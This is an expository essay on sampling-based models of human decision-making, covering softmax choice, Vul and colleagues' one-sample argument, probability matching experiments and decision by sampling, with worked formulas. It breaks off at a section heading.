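# Sampling-based models of human decisions and the choice variability they predict

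## Why the same person chooses differently, and where the noise might arise

Choice variability, which economists also call stochastic choice, is the tendency of a person to choose differently when offered the same options again, even after learning nothing new. Sampling-based models explain it by assuming that a person decides using a few possible outcomes, hypotheses or remembered values that come to mind, and that a different few come to mind the next time. Most other models assume that the person works out what each option is worth and then chooses with some error. The difference matters for predicting choices, and it matters more for inferring what a person wants from their choices.

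Laboratory evidence that people vary their choices goes back to the 1950s. In 1951 Mosteller and Nogee offered people the same bet several times, with stated odds, and used the proportion of times each person accepted to measure utility. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) calls this perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with decoys in between, and many of them gave different answers to the same question. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes the effect as widely documented.

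In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) gave 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, each paying out tokens on the roll of a four-sided die. Each pair appeared three times, scattered over 40 rounds. The students saw no results along the way, so they had nothing to learn from, and they earned money for only one randomly selected round, so they had no reason to hedge across rounds. Still, 90% of them switched lotteries at least once when the same pair came up again. Nearly all the switching happened on four "hard" pairs, where neither lottery is plainly better, such as one paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 against one paying 16, 16, 94 or 94. In a later part, the experimenters told the students that each question would come three times in a row, and 71% still switched. Half switched on a single question with stakes ten times higher.

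There are three usual explanations for why the same person chooses differently. Their preferences may shift with mood or circumstance, they may have stable preferences but fail to act on them reliably, or they may vary their choices on purpose, to hedge. Sampling models fall under the second. Agranov and Ortoleva favour hedging for most of their students, because 61% switched both when repetitions of a question were far apart and when they came in a row, and because most of those who switched within a row said afterwards that they had done so deliberately. About 29% also paid a token at least once to let a simulated coin decide. The argument from repetition assumes, as the two economists acknowledge, that a person who knows the question is the same does not think it through again. Someone who did would also vary within a row, without wanting to hedge. The students' own explanations are harder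 to dismiss, and some choice variability is probably deliberate.

### Two gambles and the terms for discussing them

Two simple choices illustrate most of the differences between the theories. In both, the chooser can take 3 points for sure or a gamble that pays either more points or nothing. The frequent-win gamble offers an 80% chance of 4 points, and the rare-win gamble offers a 10% chance of 32 points. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered both choices to students in Haifa, paying two cents a point. Among those who read a description of the odds, 36% took the frequent-win gamble and 48% took the rare-win gamble. Each student answered only once, so these figures show that people disagreed on both choices, but they don't directly measure how one person's choices vary from day to day.

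The expected value of an option is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The frequent-win gamble has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and the rare-win gamble 0.1 × 32 = 3.2, so both beat the sure 3 by 0.2 on average. Utility is what a payoff is worth to the person who gets it, which need not be proportional to the amount. If utility is the square root of points, the sure 3 has a utility of 1.73 and the frequent-win gamble an expected utility of only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so someone maximizing expected utility should refuse the gamble.

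Often the probabilities do not come printed on a card and the chooser has to work them out from evidence. The posterior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns to the possibilities after taking the evidence into account. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, use the example of a cake that has already been in the oven for 45 minutes: the posterior over its total baking time gives nothing to 30 minutes, a good deal to an hour and very little to four hours. The expected utility of an action A is then an average over every possible state of the world s:

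EU(A) = Σ P(s | evidence) × U(A, s)

With many possible states nobody can carry out this sum exactly. A sample is one possibility drawn at random according to its probability: one imagined baking time, say, or one imagined play of the frequent-win gamble, which comes out as 4 or as 0. A Monte Carlo estimate replaces the full average with the average over k samples:

EU(A) ≈ (1/k) × (U(A, s₁) + … + U(A, s_k))

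Five imagined plays of the frequent-win gamble might come out 4, 4, 0, 4, 4, which gives the correct estimate of 3.2. Another five might come out 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, for an estimate of 2.4, and another five might all be wins, for an estimate of 4.0. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error is the standard deviation of a single outcome divided by the square root of k, the number of imagined plays.

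That error differs greatly between the two gambles. A single play has a standard deviation of 1.6 points in the frequent-win gamble and 9.6 in the rare-win gamble. To reduce the typical error to 0.1, half the gap between 3.2 and 3, a chooser would need 256 samples of the frequent-win gamble and 9,216 of the rare-win one. Statisticians who estimate this way use sample sizes of that order. Vul and colleagues cite a standard textbook, according to which 100 samples are often enough but 2,500 or more may be necessary where rare events matter. Psychologists who think that people decide by sampling propose far fewer samples, often just one, after which the chooser takes whichever option did best (the k-sample rule).

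### Softmax choice

The commonest model of variable choice involves no samples. Softmax choice, also called logit or Boltzmann choice, gives each option a value v and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to exp(βv). For two options A and B:

P(A) = exp(βv(A)) / (exp(βv(A)) + exp(βv(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(v(A) − v(B))))

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably a person chooses the better option. If the frequent-win gamble is valued at its expected value of 3.2 and the alternative at 3, the person takes the gamble 50% of the time at β = 0, 55% at β = 1, 73% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 20.

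The formula follows exactly from a simple account of what happens on each occasion. The chooser's value for each option gets a fresh random addition, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. In Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model*, the additions are independent and follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, for which the probability of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)). At β = 1, suppose one day the gamble gets an addition of 0.4 and the sure thing 1.1. The totals are 3.6 and 4.1, so the chooser takes the sure thing. The next day the additions are 0.9 and −0.2, the totals are 4.1 and 2.8, and the chooser gambles. Over many days, the chooser gambles 55% of the time.

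Adding independent Gumbel noise to each option's value and choosing the larger total produces the softmax formula. Let d = β(v(A) − v(B)), with everything scaled so that the noise is standard Gumbel. If A's draw is x, then A wins whenever B's draw is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−x − d)). Averaging over all x, with the substitution t = exp(−x), gives the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Train's *Logit* (2010) traces the formula's history from R. Duncan Luce's work in 1959 to Daniel McFadden's in 1974, including its link to extreme-value noise.

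Softmax choice depends only on the difference in value between the options, so if value means expected value, it predicts the same 55% for the rare-win gamble as for the frequent-win gamble. It also predicts that people waver more when the options are closer in value. Agranov and Ortoleva's students did not behave that way. One pair set a lottery paying 17, 17, 18 or 18 tokens against a certain 17. The expected values differ by half a token, yet only 6% of the students ever switched. In the pair with 38, 38, 38 or 77 against 16, 16, 94 or 94, the gap is 7.25 tokens, and 39% switched. Softmax could still fit these results if expected value is the wrong measure, since a cautious person may find the second pair evenly matched. Agranov and Ortoleva tested for this by estimating each student's attitude to risk, and whether a pair was "hard" still predicted switching far better than the gap in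 utility did. Their estimate came from a single investment decision per student, so it was rough.

### Noise after the valuing or during it

In this account, the chooser has the values right, but something unrelated to the gamble's outcomes then sways the choice. Many economists would not call this an error. They treat the random additions as real features of the options that the chooser sees and the researcher does not, so each choice is the best one available. In both versions, the noise has nothing to do with how the chooser arrived at 3.2.

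A person who decides by sampling may never compute a gamble's expected value. Instead, they estimate its worth from a few possible outcomes that come to mind, and the estimate is noisy because those outcomes differ each time. Once they have drawn the samples, the rest of the decision need not involve any randomness. The amount of noise then depends on the gamble's possible payoffs and their probabilities.

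The cake question offers one way to tell these apart. If people computed the best estimate of the baking time and then made small errors in reporting it, their answers should cluster around that estimate. If each person reported a sampled time, the answers should be as spread out as the posterior. Vul and colleagues compared the spread of answers with the posterior for seven everyday quantities, from film running times to the reigns of pharaohs, and found a close match, with some deviations. Guesses about human life spans, for example, were too tightly clustered. The match is good evidence against small errors around a best answer, but weaker evidence that any one person samples, since a crowd of people who each hold a fixed but different opinion could produce the same spread.

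Mezzadri and Woodford (2026), in *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, studied this question with a task that does not depend on taste. They showed 112 people two sequences of seven numbers, one number from each sequence at a time, and asked which sequence had the higher average. Only the pairing of the numbers changed across conditions. People were most accurate when the numbers shown together were close in size. A model in which the chooser values each sequence separately and then compares the totals with some noise cannot produce that result, so at least part of the imprecision arises during the comparison. The result is also hard to reconcile with the simplest sampling models, because pairing would not affect a chooser who sampled from each sequence independently.

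### What an observer has to assume

An observer, whether a person or a machine, can try to infer someone's goals or rewards by watching their choices. Economists have done this for decades with discrete choice models. In machine learning the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers try to recover the rewards of people such as drivers and physicians. Because the observer sees actions but never rewards, it needs an observation model, which is a formula for how likely each choice would be under each possible goal or reward.

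What an observer infers from a choice can depend heavily on how much noise they assume. In one example, the observer thinks the chooser is equally likely to care only about average winnings, which makes the frequent-win gamble worth 3.2, or to dislike risk, which makes it worth only 2.5. The chooser takes the gamble over the sure 3. If the observer assumes softmax choice with β = 2, the chance of choosing the gamble was 60% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second, so the probability that the chooser cares only about the average rises from 50% to 69%. With β = 10, it rises to 99%. If the observer assumes that people never err, it rises to 100%, but a single refusal of the same gamble the next day would rule out both hypotheses.

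Observers who allow for noise mostly use softmax. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain why the older assumption of perfect choice is too strict for behavioural data, where people sometimes take the worse action. Softmax gives every action some probability but favours the better ones. Doubling all the rewards and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, as does adding the same amount to every option's reward, so the observer has to fix the scale and the zero point by convention. This all assumes that the softmax formula is correct.

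In a long dispute over risk, conclusions about people's preferences depend partly on assumptions about noise. More people favour a safer option over a riskier one when asked to choose between them than when asked to price each, and many researchers have concluded that people have no stable preferences to measure. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that stable preferences need not give equal percentages if the two methods are noisy to different degrees. A person with a mild liking for the safer option might pick it 60% of the time under one method and 90% under the other. The team reanalysed 323 earlier experiments and, after allowing for noise and for differences between people, found about 80% statistically compatible with stable preferences. They then analysed newer data in which the same people had both chosen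 and given valuations. Assuming that the noise and the differences between people both follow a normal distribution, they rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings, with choices looking more cautious in about half of them and valuations in the other half.

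## Deciding from one sample or a few

Anyone who attributes choice variability to sampling has to explain why people would stop after one or two samples when statisticians take hundreds. Vul and colleagues answer that someone with many decisions and limited time earns more by deciding quickly and roughly than by thinking each one through. They start from the fact that estimating a probability takes far more evidence than acting on it. Bernoulli calculated that it would take more than 25,000 samples to be "morally certain" of the probability of a two-way event, meaning odds of at least 1,000 to 1 that the estimate was within a fiftieth of the truth. A driver deciding whether to reach the airport by the bridge or the tunnel only needs to know which is probably faster.

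### The majority rule for two options

Traffic can be in countless states, but the driver only needs to know which route is faster. The posterior over traffic states therefore reduces to a single number p, the probability that the more probable option is correct, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If the states in which the bridge is faster have a total probability of 70%, then p = 0.7. A driver who knows that the bridge is more likely to be faster takes it every time and is right 70% of the time, which is the best anyone can do without more information.

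A driver following the k-sample rule imagines k states of the traffic, notes which route is faster in each, and takes the route that wins more often. When k is odd, the chance q of taking the better route is the chance that most of the samples favour it, which follows the binomial distribution:

q = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to pick j samples out of k. For three samples the sum has two terms, p³ + 3p²(1 − p), and at p = 0.7 it equals 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

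Taking the better route doesn't guarantee being right, because the better route is sometimes the slower one. The driver is right either by taking the better route when it is faster or by taking the worse route when that one is:

accuracy = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p. The driver takes the bridge 70% of the time and the tunnel 30% of the time. This is probability matching, which means choosing each option as often as it is correct instead of always choosing the most likely one. A one-sample chooser matches without intending to, and perhaps without knowing p, because a single imagined state decides each choice. The accuracy is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, compared with 0.70 for always taking the bridge. It rises to 0.61 with three samples and 0.63 with five.

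A second sample does not improve accuracy. If each sample independently favors the better option with probability p, two samples both favor it with probability p² and disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A person who breaks ties with a coin flip therefore chooses the better option with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. The fourth sample and every later even-numbered one also leave accuracy unchanged, so only odd numbers of samples need considering.

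A sampler's accuracy falls short of the ideal by (2p − 1) × (1 − q), the better option's advantage times the chance of choosing the worse one. This loss is small near p = 0.5, where the options are almost equally good, and near p = 1, where even one sample rarely leads to the worse choice. With one sample, the loss is largest at p = 0.75, where it reaches 12.5 percentage points. With three samples, it never exceeds 9 points.

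The chooser doesn't know p, so Vul and colleagues average accuracy over all values of p, treating them as equally likely. With one sample the accuracy is 1 − 2p + 2p², which averages to 2/3. With three samples, putting q = 3p² − 2p³ into the accuracy formula gives an average of 0.70. Guessing gives 0.50, and the ideal reasoner averages 0.75. For any odd k the average is 3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2)). A single sample therefore achieves two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing, and the next two samples together add only 3.3 percentage points.

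### The case for few samples

That small gain has to be weighed against the cost of getting it. Vul and colleagues assume that a sample costs only time, that the chooser faces one decision after another, that the aim is to earn as much as possible per unit of time, and that every value of p is equally likely. The key quantity is the ratio r of the time it takes to act to the time it takes to draw one sample. If acting takes two seconds and imagining a state of the traffic takes a fifth of a second, r is 10. Measuring time in samples, a decision takes r + k units, so the chooser should pick the k that gives the highest value of

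average reward per decision / (r + k)

Suppose first that a correct choice earns a dollar and a mistake costs nothing. In the paper's example, acting and drawing a sample each take one second, so r = 1. In 100 seconds, a chooser who guesses makes 100 choices and earns about $50. A chooser who draws one sample per decision makes only 50 choices, so even perfect accuracy would earn only $50. The average accuracy of two-thirds earns about $33. Guessing and drawing one sample earn the same when 0.5/r = 0.667/(r + 1), which gives r = 3. When r is below 3, guessing earns the most.

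If mistakes cost as much as correct choices earn, guessing earns nothing on average, so some thought always pays. One sample earns 0.667 − 0.333 = 0.333 per decision and three samples earn 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. They break even when 0.333/(r + 1) = 0.40/(r + 3), which gives r = 9. The same calculation for larger numbers gives these ranges:

| Samples per decision | Average accuracy | Best choice if mistakes are free | Best choice if mistakes cost as much as successes earn |
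|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | r below 3 | never |
| 1 | 0.667 | r from 3 to 39 | r below 9 |
| 3 | 0.700 | r from 39 to 95 | r from 9 to 25 |
| 5 | 0.714 | r from 95 to 175 | r from 25 to 49 |

Vul and colleagues state their thresholds more loosely. They write that r must be "2 or greater" for any sampling to be worthwhile when mistakes carry no penalty, and that one sample is best for ratios "less than 10" when mistakes are penalized. Their figures may differ slightly from the exact ones because they compared rates numerically on a set of ratios with gaps between them. At r = 2, guessing still earns 0.25 per unit of time, against 0.22 for choosing from one sample.

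They think a ratio of about 10 is reasonable for laboratory tasks, since a trial lasts a few seconds and considering one hypothesis might take a few hundred milliseconds, though they call this speculation. At exactly 10, the best number of samples in the table is one if mistakes carry no penalty and three if they do. With the penalty, three samples earn only 1.5% more than one. A hundred samples would earn about 85% less than three. So this is a strong argument against long deliberation in such tasks, but a weak one for choosing between one sample and three.

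The idea that people decide from one sample or a few also bears on a dispute about whether matching is rational. In many learning experiments, a group's answers are distributed in the same proportions as an ideal reasoner's posterior, and psychologists often count this as evidence that people reason in line with probability theory. Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, object that it should count as evidence against that claim. If everyone gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and wants to be right, everyone should pick the last, because that is right 40% of the time and picking in proportion is right only 34% of the time. They conclude that it can't all be true that people update their beliefs correctly, that they pick the best option given those beliefs, that experiments give everyone the same prior beliefs and goals, and that answers match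 the posterior.

Vul and colleagues in effect replace the claim that people pick the best option on each occasion with the claim that they do as well as they can given the time that thinking takes. Eberhardt and Danks would not find this change sufficient by itself. They argue that under a weaker notion of rationality, reasoning by probability theory is not the only rational kind, and that matching supports the theory only alongside further assumptions that researchers can and should test. The argument about thinking time does make such assumptions. If it is right, people should think more when thinking takes less time or matters more.

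### Stopping early, more options and continuous answers

Nobody would sensibly fix k in advance. A driver who plans on five samples and finds that the first three all favour the bridge has no reason to imagine two more. A more efficient rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, is to keep sampling until one option leads by T samples and then take it. Its choice probabilities have a simple form. Take any sequence of samples that ends with the better option ahead by T, and swap every sample for its opposite. The result is a sequence that ends with the worse option ahead by T, and the original is (p/(1 − p))^T times as likely. That holds for every such pair, so

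q = p^T / (p^T + (1 − p)^T)

which turns out to be a softmax choice on the log odds. With T = 1 this is the one-sample rule. With T = 2 and p = 0.7, q is 0.845 and the chooser needs 3.4 samples on average. A chooser who always takes five samples does slightly worse, at 0.837.

A decision-maker can also stop as soon as either alternative has a set number of samples in its favour. Stopping at three gives the same choices as always taking five samples, but at p = 0.7 it needs only 3.9 on average. Vul and colleagues computed the best threshold for each stopping rule while varying how long an action takes relative to a sample. Rules that stop early earn somewhat more when samples are quick to draw, but they use nearly the same number on average as taking a fixed number. When mistakes carry no penalty, the best average is at most one sample as long as an action takes less than 25 times as long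 as a sample.

They found much the same for choices among 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, only one of which is correct. One sample is still best over a wide range of costs, but as the cost per sample falls, the best number rises faster when there are more options, reaching 75 in the cases they computed. At a fixed cost, the best number grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, while accuracy falls. People's response times follow the same logarithmic pattern, known as the Hick–Hyman law, and their accuracy also falls as options are added if the experimenter lets them trade it for speed. This favours the theory over earlier explanations of the law, which assumed that people try to keep their accuracy constant.

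Here a single sample is a whole imagined state of the world and shows which of the 32 options is best in that state. Often, though, a chooser has to examine each option separately. *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021) models a chooser who divides limited time among many options and gets noisy evidence only about the ones being examined. With little time, the best policy is to split it evenly among exactly five options and ignore the rest, however the rewards are distributed. With more time, the number worth examining grows, but more slowly than the time does.

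For continuous answers, such as where to aim or how long to wait for a late friend, Vul and colleagues assume that the reward falls off in a bell curve around the right answer. The chooser answers with the average of k samples from a posterior that is also bell-shaped. If the posterior has standard deviation σ and the reward curve has standard deviation w, the expected reward, as a share of the maximum, is

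w / √(w² + σ²(1 + 1/k))

If the target is wide compared with the uncertainty, the samples make no difference, as when dropping paper into a large bin directly under your hand. When the target's width and the uncertainty are comparable, careful aim helps: with w = σ, one sample earns 0.58 and a perfect average 0.71. Up to about 70 samples can then be worthwhile if they take little enough time. Vul and colleagues add that thinking is also pointless when the target is tiny, as when throwing paper from the Empire State Building at a bin on the ground, but their own assumptions don't quite support that. Under the formula, a perfect average hits a tiny target about 41% more often than a single sample does, and a 41% gain is worth the same to someone who counts reward per unit of time, however small the reward.

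### Do people sample more when more is at stake?

Experiments on probability matching provide the largest body of data for testing whether people adjust their thinking to the rewards it earns. In the classic experiment, participants predict which of two lights will come on in each trial, often for a small payment. The lights come on in random order, say green 70% of the time and red 30%. Many people match these probabilities, predicting green about 70% of the time. Vulkan (2000) surveyed these experiments in *An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching*, and Vul and colleagues reanalysed the 25 studies in that survey that rewarded participants for right and wrong answers.

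The analysis used two numbers for each study. The first was the stakes, meaning the extra money per trial that a participant would earn by always predicting the likelier light instead of matching. If the likelier light has probability p, the stakes are (2p − 1)(1 − p) times the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer. At p = 0.7 and one cent per correct answer, that is 0.12 cents. The second was the number of samples people took, estimated from how often they predicted the likelier light. The estimate assumes that people stop sampling when one option leads by T samples, so T is the log odds of choosing the likelier light divided by the log odds of that light coming on. If people pick the 70% light 85% of the time, T is 1.73/0.85, or about 2, which means between three and four samples per decision on average. Exact matching gives T = 1, which means one sample per decision.

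People came closer to always choosing the more likely light in studies where doing so paid better. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between the stakes and the estimated number of samples was 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81).

This correlation is encouraging for the theory, but it has other possible explanations. The studies came from different laboratories and differed in many ways besides pay. The probability of the more likely light is also used to calculate both numbers, which could produce part of the correlation. Softmax choice with a fixed inverse temperature predicts the correlation too, since larger rewards mean larger differences in value. The prediction also doesn't follow directly from the argument that sampling takes time. Multiplying every payment by ten raises the reward per unit of time tenfold for any number of samples, so the best number of samples stays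 the same. Higher pay should lead to more thinking only if thinking uses something whose value doesn't grow with the pay, such as effort, or time that the participant could use outside the experiment.

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling*, include such a cost. Their chooser doesn't know how much each option is worth and incurs a fixed cost for each unit of time spent finding out. If the stakes rise but the cost of time doesn't, the chooser does better by deliberating longer. Their model also predicts that people's quicker decisions tend to be better, provided their expectations are correct. They report that this fits the observed link between speed and accuracy better than the classical diffusion model, in which the chooser already knows how far apart the options are in value.

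### Where the assumptions matter

Putting a fixed value on time also lets us analyze decisions that come only once, such as buying a house. Maximizing reward per unit of time is a more natural goal for someone who will face many similar questions. Suppose that a sample takes half a second and that the chooser's time is worth $72 an hour, so that each sample costs one cent. With p uniform, going from k samples to k + 2 raises average accuracy by 1/(2(k + 2)(k + 4)). On a question worth a dollar, going from one sample to three gains 3.3 cents and going from three to five gains 1.4 cents. Each step uses two cents' worth of time, so the chooser should stop at three. On a decision worth $10,000, the same calculation gives about 500 samples. That is about four minutes of thought, which is reasonable for a house but far more than "one and done" suggests. Vul and colleagues accept that people think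 harder when a mistake has worse consequences, and give the example of choosing whether to go north or south on a motorway, where turning back may take miles.

It is also uncertain whether people maximize reward per unit of time even when decisions repeat. *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes* (2016) compares the amount of evidence people wait for with the amount that would earn the most. On easy trials, some participants waited for too much and others for too little. The paper also cites earlier studies in which people waited for too much, and others in which they moved closer to the optimum after about 14 sessions of practice. Someone who hates being wrong will rationally wait for more evidence than the payments justify. But when evidence accumulates gradually, mathematicians have shown that any pattern of stopping is optimal for some cost of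 time. The claim that people think for the optimal amount of time is therefore testable only when the researcher fixes the cost of time independently.

The assumption that p is uniformly distributed is less of a problem. If most decisions are nearly certain, the first sample settles them, and if most are close to even, samples hardly help. Vul and colleagues point out that taking more samples is worthwhile when p is usually around 0.7. But even if p is always 0.7, with r = 10 and penalized mistakes, the best number of samples is only five, compared with three under the uniform assumption.

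The payoffs matter much more. If a mistake costs twice what a correct choice earns and the chooser has to answer every question, one sample is right two-thirds of the time and earns an average of 2/3 − 2 × 1/3 = 0, however quickly the chooser works. At r = 10, the best number of samples is seven. Vul and colleagues leave out payoffs in this range because an ideal reasoner would refuse some of the bets, but people can't always refuse.

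Sampling does even worse when a rare outcome is a disaster. Vul and colleagues give the example of Russian roulette, in which one of six chambers holds a bullet and surviving brings a small reward. A chooser who imagines a single pull of the trigger sees no bullet five times out of six, and even with five samples there is a 40% chance of never imagining it. A few samples therefore often make the game look safe, although its expected utility is terrible. Collapsing the posterior into "correct" and "incorrect" hides this problem because it treats all mistakes as equally bad. Vul and colleagues suggest that people may imagine extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, an idea that *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops. This would make choosers more likely to imagine the bullet, but the samples would no longer come from the posterior, so deciding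 from one sample would no longer produce probability matching.

The theory also assumes that people can draw independent samples from the exact posterior. Most algorithms that computer scientists use for this can't. Markov chain Monte Carlo, one of the most common, moves between neighbouring possibilities and needs many steps before its position reflects the posterior, and even then each position resembles the one before. Vul and colleagues reply that their "sample" corresponds to many such steps, so it is probably slow to produce. They cite work by Falk Lieder and others suggesting that very few steps are optimal when each step takes time, even though the result is biased. Slow samples do favour taking fewer, but they are hard to reconcile with the paper's own estimate of a few hundred milliseconds per sample. If one exact sample took as long as the action, r would be 1, and a chooser who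 loses nothing by making mistakes should guess at random. People do better than that, so either samples are fairly quick or people don't draw them from the exact posterior.

People can use a slow sample for more than one decision. For example, someone who has thought of a rule for telling two categories apart can apply it to dozens of new cases. Reuse reduces the sampling time per decision, which makes it worthwhile to take more samples. It also makes mistakes cluster, because a bad sample can affect every decision based on it.

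### Other reasons for probability matching

Taking one sample per decision produces probability matching, but people might match for other reasons. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, review evidence that many people match deliberately. In one of their experiments, participants saw ten pairs of cups, each with one green and one red cup. The experimenters had hidden a dollar coin under one cup in each pair by rolling a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red. Participants knew all this and could keep every coin they found. The two most common responses were to guess green for all ten pairs and to guess green for exactly seven. Afterwards, the experimenters described both strategies and asked which would earn more. Over 40% of those who had matched chose guessing green every time. When the experimenters asked this before the guessing, fewer people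 matched.

Koehler and James think that people who hear "70% green" and "ten tries" automatically expect seven greens and three reds, and then predict that mix. James and Koehler (2011), in *Banking on a Bad Bet*, tested this by varying how much the ten predictions looked like one series. Some participants predicted the same game ten times, while others predicted ten different games, such as a wheel spin or a draw from a bingo cage. In every game, the likelier outcome had a 70% chance. Of those who had one repeated game, 38% matched the probabilities exactly and 44% always chose the likelier outcome. With ten different games, 3% matched exactly and 70% always chose the likelier outcome.

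These figures are hard to explain if people draw one sample per prediction. A person who samples afresh for each prediction should behave the same way whether or not the games look alike. With a 70% chance of predicting the more likely outcome each time, they would do so in exactly seven of ten games only 27% of the time. But among participants with the repeated game who didn't always choose the more likely outcome, about two-thirds predicted it exactly seven times, which looks much more like counting than chance.

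A rival explanation is that people match because they are looking for a pattern. If the lights followed a hidden sequence, a person who had found it would predict green 70% of the time and always be right. Gaissmaier and Schooler found that people who matched in a random series were better than others at spotting a real pattern when one appeared later. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found that people randomized more if they thought they had detected a pattern or had taken classes in probability and statistics. The finding about classes is some evidence against the view that matching is simply a failure of reasoning, although Koehler and James cite several studies in which people with higher test scores matched less.

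People don't seem to need to look for patterns in order to match, though. Koehler and James told people that a bag held 30 green and 10 red marbles and gave them the results of 40 earlier draws, either one by one or as totals. People then predicted 20 more draws at 50 cents each, either one by one or by giving the total number of greens and reds. They matched equally often in all conditions, even when they had no sequence to search. The predictions given as totals are also a problem for sampling, because people made a single decision about how many greens to predict, and imagining one marble couldn't have led them to choose 15 out of 20.

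Feedback slowly moves people away from matching. Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy told participants after every 50 predictions how well they had done and how well they could have done with the best strategy. After 300 predictions, 6 of 16 people had at some point chosen the likelier outcome 50 times in a row, as had 8 of 12 in a version with 1,800 predictions. Newell and Rakow told participants the odds at the start, yet those who saw the results still moved further towards always choosing the likelier option than those who did not. Someone who knows the odds learns nothing from the results, so Koehler and James suspect that reward simply strengthens the habit of choosing the option that pays more often.

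A defender of the sampling account can reply that it isn't meant to explain these experiments. Newell, Koehler, James and colleagues (2013) point out that participants who know the odds can see which option is better before making any choice. The driver choosing between bridge and tunnel doesn't know the odds, and imagining a few states of the traffic may be the only way to estimate them. People may well sample when the answer depends on a complicated model of the world and do something else when they are told the odds. But the 25 studies behind the correlation between stakes and samples also used simple prediction tasks, in which people learn the odds of two outcomes by watching them. If matching in such tasks often comes from expectations or habits, those studies provide little evidence about sampling, and the time-cost argument loses its main behavioural test.

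Vul and colleagues restrict their claim that people decide from a few samples to cases where people choose what they think is likely to be true, such as whether an object belongs to a category. When people give graded judgments, such as how similar two things are, they seem to draw on many more samples or on the whole posterior. In simple perception and movement, such as pointing at a target, they often perform close to the ideal.

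## Decision by sampling: value as rank among remembered amounts

A driver choosing between the bridge and the tunnel only has to imagine which route is faster, but someone who imagines winning 4 points also has to judge how good that is. *Decision by sampling* (Stewart, Chater and Brown, 2006) proposes that people have no stable internal scale for this. They bring a few other amounts to mind, partly from the choice at hand and partly from memory, and count how many the amount in question exceeds. On this account, sampling explains why people value money as they do, as well as why their choices vary.

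Apart from recall, the theory needs only two mental operations, comparing and counting, and people do both well. Most people can tell which of two tones is louder but are poor at saying how loud a single tone is. They are also good at keeping track of how often things happen.

### Counting wins

The value of an amount is its relative rank, meaning the share of the other amounts in mind that it beats:

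r = (R − 1) / (N − 1)

An amount's value is (R − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of amounts in mind, including the one being judged, and R is its rank, counting up from the worst. In *Decision by Sampling*, Stewart (2009) uses the example of a £12 gain when £1, £5, £33, £45 and £82 come to mind. The £12 ranks third from the bottom of six, so its value is 2/5, or 0.4. The size of the differences doesn't matter, even though £82 is far larger than £12 and £5 only a little smaller, because each comparison counts only as a win or a loss.

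On another day, five other amounts would come to mind. Suppose that 40% of the amounts in the person's memory are below £12 and that each sample is an independent random draw. The number of wins then follows the binomial distribution:

| Remembered amounts that £12 beats | Value of £12 | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 25.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 34.6% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 23.0% |
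| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 7.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1.0% |

The same person therefore values the same £12 at 0.2 or less about a third of the time, and at 0.6 or more nearly as often. The average value is 0.4 however many amounts come to mind, but the standard deviation falls from 0.22 with five samples to 0.11 with twenty. The standard deviation also depends on how the amount ranks among those in memory. With five samples, it is only 0.10 for a gain larger than 95% of them.

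If the person also has to judge £20, it matters whether the two amounts share a sample. Suppose half of the amounts in memory are below £20. With a separate sample of five for each, £12 gets the higher value 26% of the time. With one sample of five for both, £12 never gets the higher value, but the two tie 59% of the time, when no sampled amount falls between them. People hardly ever prefer £12 to £20, so a sensible version of the theory has to use the same sample for both or let people compare the two directly.

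### Standards of comparison instead of possible outcomes

Under the k-sample rule, the chooser samples possible results of each option. Every sample of the sure option is 3 points, so its value has no noise. With enough samples, the chooser takes the frequent-win gamble (an 80% chance of 4 points).

In decision by sampling, a person judges the 3 and the 4 by comparing them with amounts sampled from memory, which need not have anything to do with the gamble. If 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 come to mind, the 3 and the 4 each exceed two of them, so winning 4 looks no better than keeping 3. If 1, 2, 3.5, 10 and 20 come to mind, the 4 exceeds three and the 3 exceeds two. The value of the sure 3 also varies with the sample. Drawing more samples removes this noise, but the value of each amount then approaches its relative rank among all the amounts the person remembers, so choices don't move towards expected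 value. The gamble may therefore look bad however long the person thinks.

The two accounts also differ in what should affect a choice. If people only imagine how a gamble might turn out, the prices they paid that morning should not matter, because those prices are unrelated to the odds. Under decision by sampling, the prices can matter a good deal, because they are among the amounts that come to mind. The accounts are compatible, though, since a person could imagine a few outcomes and then judge each by its rank.

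### How everyday amounts could produce the usual curves

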